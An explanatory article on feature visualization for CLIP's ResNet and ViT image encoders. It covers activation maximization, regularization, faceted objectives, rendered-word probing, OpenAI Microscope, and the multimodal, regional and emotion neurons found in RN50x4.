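# Feature visualization of CLIP image encoders with ResNet and ViT backbones

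## What are CLIP's image encoders, and how does activation maximization work on them?

Feature visualization is a family of methods for finding out what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to. In the best-known method, activation maximization, a program starts from random noise and gradually adjusts the pixels until a chosen part of the network responds strongly. A person then looks at the picture and tries to identify what it shows. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) starts from a similar idea in neuroscience, where researchers try to learn what a brain cell does by finding the stimuli that make it fire most.

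CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of models, introduced by OpenAI in 2021, that score how well a caption fits an image. Each model has an image encoder, which turns the image into a vector of at least 512 numbers, and a text encoder, which turns the caption into a vector of the same length. The score depends on how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The image encoder's backbone, or architecture, is either a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, or a vision transformer (ViT).

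Researchers have applied activation maximization to both backbones. In the ResNets, they found neurons that respond to a concept, such as Spider-Man, in photographs, drawings and images of written words. There are fewer results for the ViTs, and researchers disagree about how to interpret them. The two backbones process images so differently that "neuron" has to be defined separately for each.

### Training on images and captions

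Image classifiers before CLIP mostly learned from a fixed list of labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) sought broader supervision by collecting 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query.

Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict each image's caption. It learned to recognize objects three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words the caption contained, regardless of order. They then switched to the even easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption, which improved efficiency another fourfold.

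This training is contrastive, meaning that it compares each correct image-caption pair with incorrect ones. For a batch of N pairs, the two encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors. A learned linear map carries each vector into a shared space, where the program scales it to length one. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The dot products between all image and text vectors form an N × N table, with N entries for real pairs and N² − N for mismatches. The program multiplies the table by a learned scaling factor and computes a cross-entropy loss in both directions. Each image should score highest with its own caption, and each caption with its own image. Training minimizes the average of the two losses. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each image is compared with 32,767 wrong captions as well as the right one.

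The same dot product lets CLIP classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes one sentence per class ("A photo of a dog."), the text encoder converts each sentence into a vector, and CLIP predicts the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the image's vector. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. This matches the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images.

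Captions name people, places, brands and moods as well as objects, so representing all of these helps an image encoder match pictures to captions. Being able to read text in pictures also helps, presumably because the words in a picture often recur in its caption. Radford and colleagues noticed early in development that CLIP was learning to read, though unevenly. On handwritten digits, zero-shot CLIP did worse than a simple classifier fitted to the raw pixels.

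### An image in the ResNet

Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets and three ViTs. Among the ResNets, RN50x4 matters most for feature visualization. It uses about four times the compute of a ResNet-50 and takes 288 × 288 pixel images.

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, and the resulting grid is called a channel. As the image passes through the layers, the grids become coarser and the number of channels grows. In OpenAI's code, as reproduced in the documentation of the software library Backprop, the last grid is 1/32 as wide as the input. A 288-pixel-wide image becomes a 9 × 9 grid with 2,560 channel values at each position.

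The contrastive loss needs a single vector per image, so something has to collapse the grid. An ordinary ResNet takes the plain average over positions. CLIP's ResNets use attention pooling, which takes a weighted average and computes the weights from the image itself. The layer first averages the 81 position vectors. It then compares this average, after a learned linear map, with every position vector, and a softmax converts the results into weights Aᵢ that add up to one. Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, write the output in simplified form as

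y = W_o W_v Σᵢ Aᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ is the vector at position i and the two matrices are learned. (The actual layer does this in several parallel "heads" and counts the average itself as an extra position.) For RN50x4, y has 640 entries. How much a strong response in one corner contributes to the final vector thus depends on what else is in the picture. The channels of the last convolutional layer come before this step, so each of them still has a location for every value.

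### An image in the ViT

The vision transformer, described by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applies the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to pieces of an image in place of words. It has no sliding filters. CLIP's version follows this design with small changes.

In ViT-B/16, for example, "B" stands for the "Base" size and 16 is the side of a patch in pixels. A 224 × 224 pixel image divides into 14 × 14 = 196 square patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, which a learned linear map converts into a vector called the patch token. This vector also has 768 entries, a coincidence of this model's size. The model adds a learned position vector to each patch token, because the token otherwise has no information about where its patch was. It also adds a class token at the front of the sequence. The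 class token doesn't correspond to any patch and starts from the same learned values for every image. The transformer therefore processes 197 tokens.

The tokens pass through 12 blocks, each with two steps. The first is self-attention, in which every token produces a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches another's key determines how much of the other's value the first token receives. Any patch can therefore influence any other in the first block. In a convolutional network, information from distant parts of the image meets only after several layers have passed it between neighbouring positions.

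The second step is the feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 entries to 3,072, applies a non-linearity called GELU, and reduces the result to 768 entries again. GELU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. Each step adds its result to the token instead of replacing it. After the last block, the model normalizes the class token and maps it to a vector of 512 numbers, which is used to compare the image with captions.

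Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that little of the ViT's design is specific to images. Convolutional networks build the two-dimensional neighbourhood into every layer, whereas a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. Only its feed-forward layers process each position separately and in the same way.

### What it means to maximize a neuron

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses "neuron" only for a channel at a single position, and "channel" for all positions together. In work on CLIP, "neuron" usually means the whole channel.

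The last convolutional layer of RN50x4 has 2,560 neurons in this sense, each with 81 values. Maximizing a neuron means finding an image that makes the sum (or, equivalently, the average) of its 81 values as large as possible. The sum doesn't constrain where or how often the neuron responds. A motif that excites the neuron at one position will also excite it at a neighboring one, so optimized images often repeat the same motif many times.

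For the ViT, *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) defines the counterpart as one entry, say the 500th, of each patch's vector at a given layer, summed over all patches. In ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels, the sum has 196 terms and excludes the class token. A patch's vector has 768 entries in most places but 3,072 in the middle of the feed-forward layer. Ghiasi and colleagues mostly use the wider vector, just after the GELU, which gives the model 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons across its 12 layers.

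Other targets also work, as long as the program can compute their gradients. Olah and colleagues list a single position, a whole layer and the score of an output class. Another target is a weighted combination of neurons, which is a direction in the space of activations.

### The objective

Write a(x) for the summed activation of the chosen neuron on image x. In its general form, which Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, build up piece by piece, the optimized image is

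x* = argmaxₓ { E_τ[ a(τ(x)) ] − λR(x) }

Here τ is a random transformation such as a small shift, and E_τ is the average over these transformations. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural by some simple measure, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The network's weights stay fixed. At each step the program transforms the current image, runs it through the network, computes how the objective would change with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels slightly to increase it.

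As a simple example, an image might have only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and an activation of 3x₁ − x₂. At the starting point (0, 0), the activation is 0 and the gradient is (3, −1), so raising the first pixel or lowering the second increases the activation. Adding 0.1 times the gradient moves the image to (0.3, −0.1), where the activation is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. A second step would raise it to 2.0, and further steps would increase it without limit. In a real network, the gradient changes at every step, so the program has to recompute it.

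### Why the plain method gives noise, and what to do about it

Without transformations or a penalty, gradient ascent raises the activation but produces an image full of fine, high-frequency patterns in which a person recognizes little. Olah and colleagues relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with small, carefully chosen changes that cause a network to misclassify them. They do not fully understand where the patterns come from, but they think part of the cause is convolutions and pooling steps that skip positions, because these imprint a checkerboard on the gradient. Another reason is that a 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528 adjustable numbers, and hardly any of their possible settings look like a photograph.

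The two-pixel example shows the problem on a small scale. Let s = x₁ + x₂ be the overall brightness and d = x₁ − x₂ the contrast between neighbours. The activation 3x₁ − x₂ then equals s + 2d. Increasing d raises the activation twice as much as increasing s by the same amount, so plain gradient ascent mostly builds contrast. At (0.3, −0.1), for example, s is 0.2 and d is 0.4.

Jitter shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each step. Suppose that it swaps our two pixels half of the time. A swap reverses the sign of d, so the activation is either s + 2d or s − 2d, and the contrast between the pixels no longer raises the average, which is s. Similarly, in a real image, a pattern that activates the neuron only when every pixel is in exactly the right place loses its advantage, while a shape that the neuron detects anywhere keeps it. Small random rotations and changes of scale work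 the same way.

Total variation is a choice of R(x) that adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In the example it would subtract λ|d|, so with λ above 2 the penalty would be larger than the gain from the contrast. It also penalizes the edges of real objects, because they too are differences between neighbouring pixels. Olah and colleagues warn that such penalties remove real detail along with the noise. Blurring the image at every step has much the same effect.

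The Fourier parameterization keeps the same objective, but the program adjusts the strengths of waves instead of pixel values. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. In natural images the broad waves carry most of the energy, so the program scales the waves to make a step of a given size move the broad ones further. In a two-pixel example, where s is the sum of the pixels and d is their difference, the program adjusts u and v, with s = 4u and d = v. The activation s + 2d becomes 4u + 2v. One gradient step from zero with step size 0.1 gives u = 0.4 and v = 0.2. Then s = 1.6 and d = 0.2, which gives pixels of 0.9 and 0.7, so the step now changes overall brightness more than the difference between the pixels. The program treats the colour channels similarly, because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together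 in photographs.

In principle, switching to Fourier coordinates changes only the path that gradient ascent takes, since the same images still maximize the activation. Olah and colleagues are unsure whether it does more in practice. Ordinary ascent keeps improving if it runs for exponentially more steps, which suggests that the Fourier version is only faster. But with all other regularizers turned off, the Fourier version also appears to reduce noise.

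Their recipe combined the Fourier parameterization with transformations. It ran for 2,560 steps, and each step shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They developed it on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. According to Fel and colleagues, deeper networks need more and stronger transformations, and for large modern networks, including ViTs, no number of transformations is enough. Fel and colleagues instead fix the strength of every wave and adjust only its phase.

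A stronger option is to search only among images that a separate generative model can produce. The results look like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts reflect the neuron and which come from the generator. All regularization involves some version of this tradeoff, because using an outside constraint to make an image look more natural leaves less of the image as evidence about the network.

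### Dataset examples, polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

The simplest check on an optimized image is to run a large collection of real images through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. These dataset examples are natural and varied, whereas optimization tends to return one extreme picture. But things occur together in photographs, so a neuron's top images may share several properties when only one drives the response. The two kinds of evidence work best together. For one GoogLeNet neuron, Olah and colleagues obtained an optimized image that suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated more images and forced them to differ from one another, the results suggested fur texture instead. The dataset examples were consistent with this, and included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Ghiasi and colleagues also map where in the image the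 neuron responds. For one ViT neuron, the optimized image resembled gravel and the top real image was a lizard on a pebbly road. The map showed that the neuron responded to the pebbles, not the lizard.

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Another GoogLeNet neuron, for example, responds to cats' faces, foxes and the bodies of cars. A neuron with several facets responds to different forms of one concept, as a grocery-store neuron does when it responds to both the outside and the inside of a shop. In both cases, optimization may blend the different things into nonsense or show only one of them, so Goh and colleagues devised a "faceted" objective for CLIP that steers the image toward one kind at a time. They judged nine of the 50 neurons they checked in the last convolutional layer to be polysemantic, but the sample is small, so 18% is only a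 rough estimate. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Some concepts may have no neuron of their own. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often recognize photographs taken in San Francisco, but its researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons or in something more complicated.

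A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds such directions by training on the activations of one layer of an already trained model. Given an activation vector h, it computes a much longer vector z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then tries to reconstruct h as W₂z + b₂. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the number or size of the active entries in z. The result is a large dictionary of sparse features, each corresponding to a direction in the layer, with only a few active for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature represents one thing, where a neuron represents several. But the training penalties don't measure whether a feature is meaningful, so a sparse feature needs the same scrutiny as a neuron. Its activation is also a differentiable function of the pixels, so researchers can maximize it with the same objective.

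## How were CLIP's ResNet neurons made legible in 2021?

The last convolutional layer of RN50x4 has 2,560 neurons, too many to design a separate experiment for each. For a first look at this layer in four CLIP models, Goh and colleagues used three kinds of evidence for each neuron: optimized images, dataset examples, and the English words that activated the neuron most when rendered as images. They also searched for captions that match a neuron. They labelled neurons by hand after looking at hundreds of stimuli that activated each one.

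Two of these tools were easy to carry over from earlier networks. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the original Spider-Man neuron by looking through dataset examples. Activation maximization needed more work, because one optimized image can't easily show that a neuron responds to a photograph, a drawing and a written word.

### Why one optimized image is not enough

Neurons with several facets are common in ordinary image classifiers too. A dog-head neuron may respond to heads turned left, turned right or facing the camera. Goh and colleagues suspect that mutual inhibition, in which the detectors for different facets suppress each other, determines whether an optimized image blends the facets or shows only one.

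Suppose a neuron combines the outputs of two earlier detectors, p for left-facing heads and q for right-facing heads. If its activation is p + q, raising either output increases it, so gradient ascent draws both heads, possibly on top of each other. If the detectors suppress each other, the activation might instead be |p − q|. Starting from noise with p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, gradient ascent then raises p and lowers q, and the image shows only left-facing heads. Slightly different noise, with q above p, would have led to only right-facing heads.

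The problem is worse in CLIP because the facets look so different from each other. Two views of a dog's head share fur, eyes and a nose, but the word "spider" and a man in a red costume share almost no shapes.

There were already two remedies. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced one in 2016. It collects very different real images that all excite the neuron and starts a separate optimization from each. This works only for facets that appear in the collection, and parts of the starting image may survive in the result. Chris Olah developed the other, which optimizes several images together and adds a diversity term that rewards different activations in an earlier layer. However, the researcher can't choose which facets come out, and the images may differ in ways unrelated to the neuron.

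### The faceted objective

Faceted feature visualization lets the researcher choose a theme, such as faces or text, and steers the optimized image toward it. The researcher runs images that show the theme and generic natural images through the lower layers of the model, then trains a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and training adjusts the weights until the sum is high for themed images and low for the others. The weights form a vector w, in which positive entries mark activations typical of the theme and negative entries mark those typical of other images.

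The next step is to split the network at the layer where the probe was trained. Let g(x) be the activations of that layer for image x, and let f be the rest of the computation, up to the neuron's activation. Ordinary activation maximization then maximizes f(g(x)). The most obvious way to add a theme is to add the probe's score:

f(g(x)) + wᵀg(x)

Goh and colleagues got far better images from a different objective:

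f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) gives the rate at which the neuron's activation changes with each activation in the lower layer. Multiplying it by g(x) estimates how much each lower-layer activation contributes to the neuron's activation. If f were linear with no constant term, these contributions would add up exactly to the neuron's activation. The new term weights each contribution by how typical it is of the theme. An entry with no effect on the neuron adds nothing to the term, even if the probe gives it a large weight.

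For example, take a lower layer with only three activations, where g = (2, 1, 3), ∇f = (1, 0, 0.5) and w = (0.2, −5, 1):

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation g | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Effect on the neuron ∇f | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Probe weight w | 0.2 | −5 | 1 | |
| Unfiltered term, w × g | 0.4 | −5 | 3 | −1.6 |
| Filtered term, w × g × ∇f | 0.4 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The unfiltered term is negative because of the second entry, which strongly affects the probe but does not affect the neuron. The filtered term excludes that entry.

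Filtering also changes the direction of gradient ascent. Between the lower layer and the last convolutional layer, a ResNet uses only convolutions, ReLUs, averages, additions and fixed scalings, so ∇f stays constant under most small changes to g. The gradient of the unfiltered objective with respect to g is then ∇f + w = (1.2, −5, 1.5), while that of the filtered objective is ∇f + w ⊙ ∇f = (1.2, 0, 1). If the theme is text and the second entry detects foliage, gradient ascent on the unfiltered objective would mostly remove foliage, which would raise the probe's score without increasing the neuron's activation.

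A probe for another theme gives the same neuron a different filtered gradient. With w = (1, 0, −1), it is (2, 0, 0). The third entry still excites the neuron, but the optimization no longer targets it, so the image will mainly show whatever the first entry detects.

The argument for the filter is plausible, but Goh and colleagues present it as a belief and judged the images by eye when comparing them. They also replaced the plain activations in Olah's diversity term with the filtered ones, and report that this dramatically improved the resulting images.

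### Where the themes came from

Goh and colleagues took the images for the architecture, indoor and nature facets from SUN397, a collection of photographs of places. For the pose facet they used PASCAL VOC 2012, whose photographs have rectangles marking the objects. The face facet combined Flickr-Faces-HQ, a set of portraits, with FairFace, a face dataset balanced by race, gender and age. That balance is useful because the probe learns whatever separates the themed images from the generic ones. If most of the faces belonged to one group, the probe could steer every face toward that group.

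OpenAI's announcement of the work also shows text and logo facets, for which Goh and colleagues do not name an image set.

A face in a face-facet image is weak evidence that the neuron prefers faces, because the researcher supplies the theme. Among the activations that affect the neuron, the objective favours those typical of faces, even when the neuron responds more strongly to something else. Comparing neurons is more informative. With the same face probe, some neurons produced smiling faces and others produced crying or shocked ones, a difference that must come mostly from the neurons.

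For their overview of the neurons, Goh and colleagues chose whichever image, ordinary or faceted, illustrated each neuron better, so the overview doesn't show how often each method works. They also had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models, for reasons they could not identify.

### Words drawn as pictures

Rendered-word probing needs no optimization. A program draws a word in black letters on a white background, runs the picture through the image encoder and records every neuron's activation. It repeats this for a long list of English words, then ranks the words for each neuron by activation. One neuron that responds to the colour yellow also responds to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

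Nobody has to guess what a drawn word shows, as they might with an optimized image. But every neuron has five top words, even if it barely responds to writing, so the ranking means little unless those words activate the neuron strongly compared with other images.

Because the rankings can be searched automatically, Goh and colleagues could estimate how common a type of neuron is. They listed the names of continents, countries, provinces and cities, along with related adjectives, currencies and names for inhabitants. In RN50x4, 64 neurons, or 2.5%, had only words from this list in their top five. In the other CLIP models, the share was between 2% and 4%.

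This count misses neurons whose top words are only indirectly geographic, such as "hockey" for a Canada neuron. Goh and colleagues therefore grouped the neurons by how many of their top five words were on the list, and estimated what fraction of each group was really regional. Their overall estimate was about 4% with a fairly strict definition and as much as 8% with a loose one. The range is wide because many neurons were hard to classify, including those only secondarily associated with a region.

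The same pictures of words also show how the neurons jointly represent a word. The program records the vector of activations for a drawn word and subtracts the average over 10,000 English words. The subtraction is needed because all the pictures share a white background and black letters. Without it, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, nearly the maximum, so the score is a poor measure of how related the words are. With it, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" still have a similarity of 0.52, so the shared background doesn't fully explain the association. This is the highest similarity that Goh and colleagues found between "Terrorist" and any word that does not contain "terror".

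The influence of spelling is harder to remove. The nearest neighbours of "xbox" include "Nintendo" and "Playstation", but also "Lightbox". Some neurons in the last convolutional layer respond to letter patterns such as "-ing" and have little to do with meaning. Goh and colleagues found that arithmetic on the word vectors, such as "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" giving "Queen", worked in some cases, provided they first masked these spelling neurons.

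### Searching for the text that matches a neuron

A different probe uses CLIP's text encoder to find the caption that best matches a single neuron. This requires a formula connecting the neuron to the caption score.

Attention pooling stands in the way, since its weights depend on the image. But if all 81 positions held the same vector x, the weights would have no effect, because they add up to one. In the simplified formula for the pooling layer, the output would then be W_o W_v x. Goh and colleagues apply this simplification to images in general. Leaving aside the scaling by vector lengths, the score for an image and a caption becomes

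xᵀWt

where x holds the 2,560 neuron values, t is the caption's vector and W is one matrix that combines the learned maps. They call the approximation "somewhat extreme" but think it captures the right structure.

Setting one neuron's entry in x to 1 and every other entry to 0 isolates that neuron. Then xᵀW is the neuron's row of W, and the best caption is the one whose vector, scaled to length one, has the largest dot product with that row. If the row were (3, 4), a caption with the vector (1, 0) would score 3 and one with (0.6, 0.8) would score 5, the highest possible.

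Goh and colleagues use hill climbing to move from one caption to the next, because text is discrete and the program can't simply follow a gradient. In general, a hill-climbing program tries a change, keeps it if the score rises, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement.

For a neuron that Goh and colleagues labelled "happy", one result was "love a smile like this !rohmatyrevolt". The readable part fits the label. The rest resembles the noise in an unregularized optimized image, probably for a similar reason, because a high score doesn't require fluent English. Goh and colleagues say they cherry-picked the published texts from a set of 28, so these examples don't show how often the search gives a clear result.

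This search and rendered-word probing both produce a list of words, but they test different things. Rendered-word probing passes an image of a word through the image encoder to test whether the neuron responds to writing. The search uses the text encoder to find which captions become more likely when the neuron is active. A neuron that detects tears could match captions about crying without responding to the written word "crying".

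The formula can also be used in reverse, to find which neurons would raise a given caption's score, because Wt assigns every neuron a weight for that caption. Goh and colleagues used this to study emotions, since English has many more words for emotions than RN50x4 has emotion neurons. They put each emotion word into three sentences, such as "i am feeling {emotion}", computed the weights and fitted a sparse classifier to find the few neurons that best distinguished one emotion from the others. They then removed some spelling-related neurons by hand. Jealousy, for instance, came out as a "success" neuron plus a "grumpy" neuron.

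Because the formula is approximate, they also tested these combinations on the real model. They ran a blank image through the encoder, artificially raised the activation of the top neuron in each combination, and checked whether the emotion word's score increased. It increased for every combination they published. This is stronger evidence than a matching label because it shows the effect of changing the neuron, but it covers only one neuron per combination.

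### The code and OpenAI Microscope

OpenAI released some code in a repository called clip-featurevis. The repository reproduces only some of the article's diagrams, according to the catalogue entry Ecosyste.ms' *clip-featurevis*. It is about 8 kilobytes, and OpenAI last changed it on 21 March 2021, less than three weeks after the article appeared. The catalogue last synchronized with it in April 2025, and SourcePulse's *CLIP-featurevis* still listed it as inactive in August 2025. Neither entry shows whether the code is still available in 2026.

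Most readers probably saw the results in OpenAI Microscope, a website for looking up individual neurons. It opened in April 2020 with eight well-known vision models, as InfoQ (2020) reported, and showed optimized images, dataset examples and plots of how units responded to families of synthetic images. OpenAI explained that producing such images for a whole model could take hundreds of GPU hours, while looking up a finished one took seconds. Each neuron also had its own link, so readers could check claims about it directly. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* quotes OpenAI as describing the site's main value as "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparison.

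In March 2021, OpenAI added optimized images, dataset examples and matching texts for every neuron in RN50x4. It also released the weights of RN50x4 and of RN101, another of the ResNets. The weights matter more in the long run because other researchers can use them to produce new images even if the website disappears.

It is unclear whether Microscope still works. OpenAI's original announcement was online in August 2026 and contained no notice of closure, but Microscope is on a separate site.

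Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, built a browser that at least partly replaces the original Microscope. It covers the 2,560 neurons in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4. For each neuron, it shows the 100 ImageNet images with the strongest responses, a map of where the neuron responds, statistics, and one optimized image made with Lucid, the software library that the original Microscope used. *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset*, which was online in May 2026, provides top ImageNet images and Lucid images for download.

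Bocini does not list faceted images or matching texts among the browser's contents. The browser also uses ImageNet, whose classes are mostly objects and animals, whereas Goh and colleagues could use held-out data from the same distribution as CLIP's training images. For a neuron that responds to a politician or a written name, the top ImageNet images may show only a weak association.

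## What did the optimized images show inside the ResNet encoders?

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* uses neuron 244 in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4 as its main example. This neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, spider-themed icons, photographs of spiders and a picture of the word "spider". It also responds to Spider-Man's secret identity, Peter Parker, and to heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. Goh and colleagues call a neuron multimodal if it responds to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words.

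They compare neuron 244 with a person detector in GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1) and with a recording from a human brain:

| | Photographs | Drawings | Written words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 483, GoogLeNet | People's faces | No significant response | No significant response |
| Neuron 244, RN50x4 | Spider-Man, spiders | Spider-Man comics, spider icons | "spider" and others |
| A unit in a human hippocampus | Halle Berry, also in costume | Halle Berry | "Halle Berry" |

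The human recording comes from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In each session the patient saw about 90 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, six times each. A unit is the signal of one neuron, or of several that the electrode can't separate. One unit fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, for a drawing of her and for the letters of her name. It also fired for pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for pictures of someone else as Catwoman.

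Such units were rare. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different views of the same person or thing. Only eight responded to both an individual and the written name. Goh and colleagues give no comparable count for CLIP, so it is unclear what share of its neurons are multimodal in this sense.

The human neuron was also more selective than neuron 244. It distinguished Halle Berry from other people in the same costume, while neuron 244 responds to both Spider-Man and spiders. Such broad responses turned out to be typical of CLIP neurons.

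### Subjects that have their own neurons

Goh and colleagues sorted neurons from the last convolutional layers of four CLIP models into families by hand. The most striking family consists of neurons for particular people. A Jesus Christ neuron, for example, responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name. But the models represent most of the people they recognize with a combination of neurons, often ones for related subjects, rather than a dedicated neuron. The Donald Trump neuron responds weakly to Mike Pence and helps to represent him.

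Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every model. Which other people get one is partly chance, but it also seems to depend on how often a person appears in the training data and how strongly people react to them. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and Goh and colleagues think data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

Region neurons respond to many things associated with one part of the world, including place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife, local scripts and the faces of the most common ethnic group. Many also respond to that region on an unlabeled world map. One Northern Hemisphere neuron responds to moose, bears, conifer forests and the top third of the map. Others respond to a single country or, like a US West Coast neuron, only part of one.

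Map responses alone are weak evidence, because a neuron may respond slightly to part of a map for an unrelated reason. So Goh and colleagues also checked whether the neuron responded to the same region on different maps and to the names of places there. Some neurons that mainly respond to another subject also pass this kind of test. A neuron for entrepreneurship responds to California, and one for cold responds to the Arctic. An angel neuron also responds to California, presumably because of Los Angeles.

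The region neurons vary between models. Every model has an Australia neuron, but some have no neuron for the United Kingdom and seem to include it in a Europe neuron. This may be because Australia is both a country and a continent, so it doesn't belong to an obvious larger group.

There are dozens of emotion neurons. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words such as "joy". The surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and to shocked faces, even when most of the face is covered. Some emotion neurons respond to a setting instead of an expression. For example, a "creative" neuron responds to art studios. Goh and colleagues stress that these neurons detect cues that people associate with an emotion, and that the person in the picture may not feel that emotion.

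The remaining families cover much of what a caption might mention:

- **Art style.** OpenAI lists neurons 75, 587 and 122 as examples. Such neurons respond to how someone drew, rendered or photographed an image, whatever it shows.
- **Brands.** These neurons recognize a company much as person neurons recognize an individual.
- **Time.** Some respond to a time of day or a season, and others to a year or a whole era.
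- **Counting.** Neurons 17, 202 and 310 respond to repeated copies of the same thing and distinguish different numbers of copies.
- **Typography.** The spelling neurons, such as the one for "-ing", also respond to rotated text and to different font sizes. They may help the model to represent words that it can't fully read.

Some neurons also generalize across languages, even though OpenAI filtered the training captions for English. A "positivity" neuron responds to drawn versions of "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and to the Indonesian "Selamat". Goh and colleagues found no case of a model connecting a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. Arabic or Chinese writing activates the neuron for the region where the script is used, but apparently as a visual pattern.

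### What the optimized images added

Most of the evidence for these families comes from dataset examples, drawn words and maps. Optimized images were rarely the only evidence, but in some cases they showed something the other methods had not.

The clearest case is a neuron for South Africa. One of its first optimized images contained the word "Imbewu", which Goh and colleagues did not recognize. They looked it up and found it was the title of a South African television drama. Since they did not know the word, they could hardly have read it into the image because they expected it. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. There are about 309 million six-letter strings, so even if a thousand South African names would have been equally convincing, random lettering would match one of them only about once in 300,000 tries. This estimate overstates the case against chance, since lettering in optimized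 images can be ambiguous and the researchers naturally reported the most striking case. Still, the image gave them a specific fact they could check elsewhere.

Optimized images can also show how parts of a concept fit together. The image for the Jesus neuron shows him as a baby in the Virgin Mary's arms, whereas a list of top words would give only names. The image for a neuron that responds to Hitler shows swastikas and a figure who seems to be giving a Nazi salute.

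But the Hitler neuron also responds to loosely related things, such as German food, that do not appear in the description of its optimized image. Gradient ascent adjusts the image to make the neuron's response as strong as it can, so weak associations are unlikely to appear.

A third use of optimized images is to decide whether a neuron responds to two different things. One GoogLeNet neuron has both cats and cars among its top images, which might only be because cats' eyes resemble headlights. But its optimized images show a complete cat's head with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. The researchers concluded that the neuron detects cats and cars separately. Dataset examples alone could not have settled this, because photographs of cats contain both the eyes and the rest of the head.

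### How many of the neurons are interpretable

The families are a selection of good examples, so they don't show how interpretable a typical neuron is. A sample of 50 neurons gives better evidence. Goh and colleagues judged 38 (76%) to be interpretable and nine (18%) to be polysemantic, though each facet of those nine made sense. They had no explanation yet for the other three (6%).

The 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share runs from 64% to 88%. It accounts for sampling error in choosing these 50 neurons, but not for the possibility that a second person would judge some of them differently. "Interpretable" is also broader than "multimodal", because a neuron that responds only to watermarks could count as interpretable without being multimodal.

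The estimate that 4% to 8% of neurons are regional has a firmer basis because it started from an automatic search for geographic words. In RN50x4, that is about 100 to 200 neurons.

A classification experiment gives some support to the neurons' labels without relying on anyone's interpretation of an image. Goh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the neurons' activations and limited it to about three neurons per ImageNet class on average. The right class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of images, which is low for a classifier but high for one that uses so few neurons to recognize each of 1,000 classes. The neurons it used for each class also fit their labels. Two bird neurons counted as evidence for eagles, magpies and storks, and a string-instrument neuron counted as evidence for violins and banjos. The test covers only subjects in ImageNet, so it can't be used to check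 the label of a neuron for jealousy or South Africa.

### Conjoined neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several subjects that usually have no obvious connection, such as cats and cars in GoogLeNet. In CLIP, Goh and colleagues noticed neurons whose subjects seem unrelated, but the words for them look or sound alike. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Another responds to actors and velociraptors, and a third to Christmas and "ass".

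They call these neurons conjoined. The concepts overlap superficially in one facet, here the spelling, but otherwise differ. A neuron that detected only the letters "Phil" would be a typographic neuron with a single, simple subject. A conjoined neuron also responds to other things associated with each of its concepts, which don't share the spelling.

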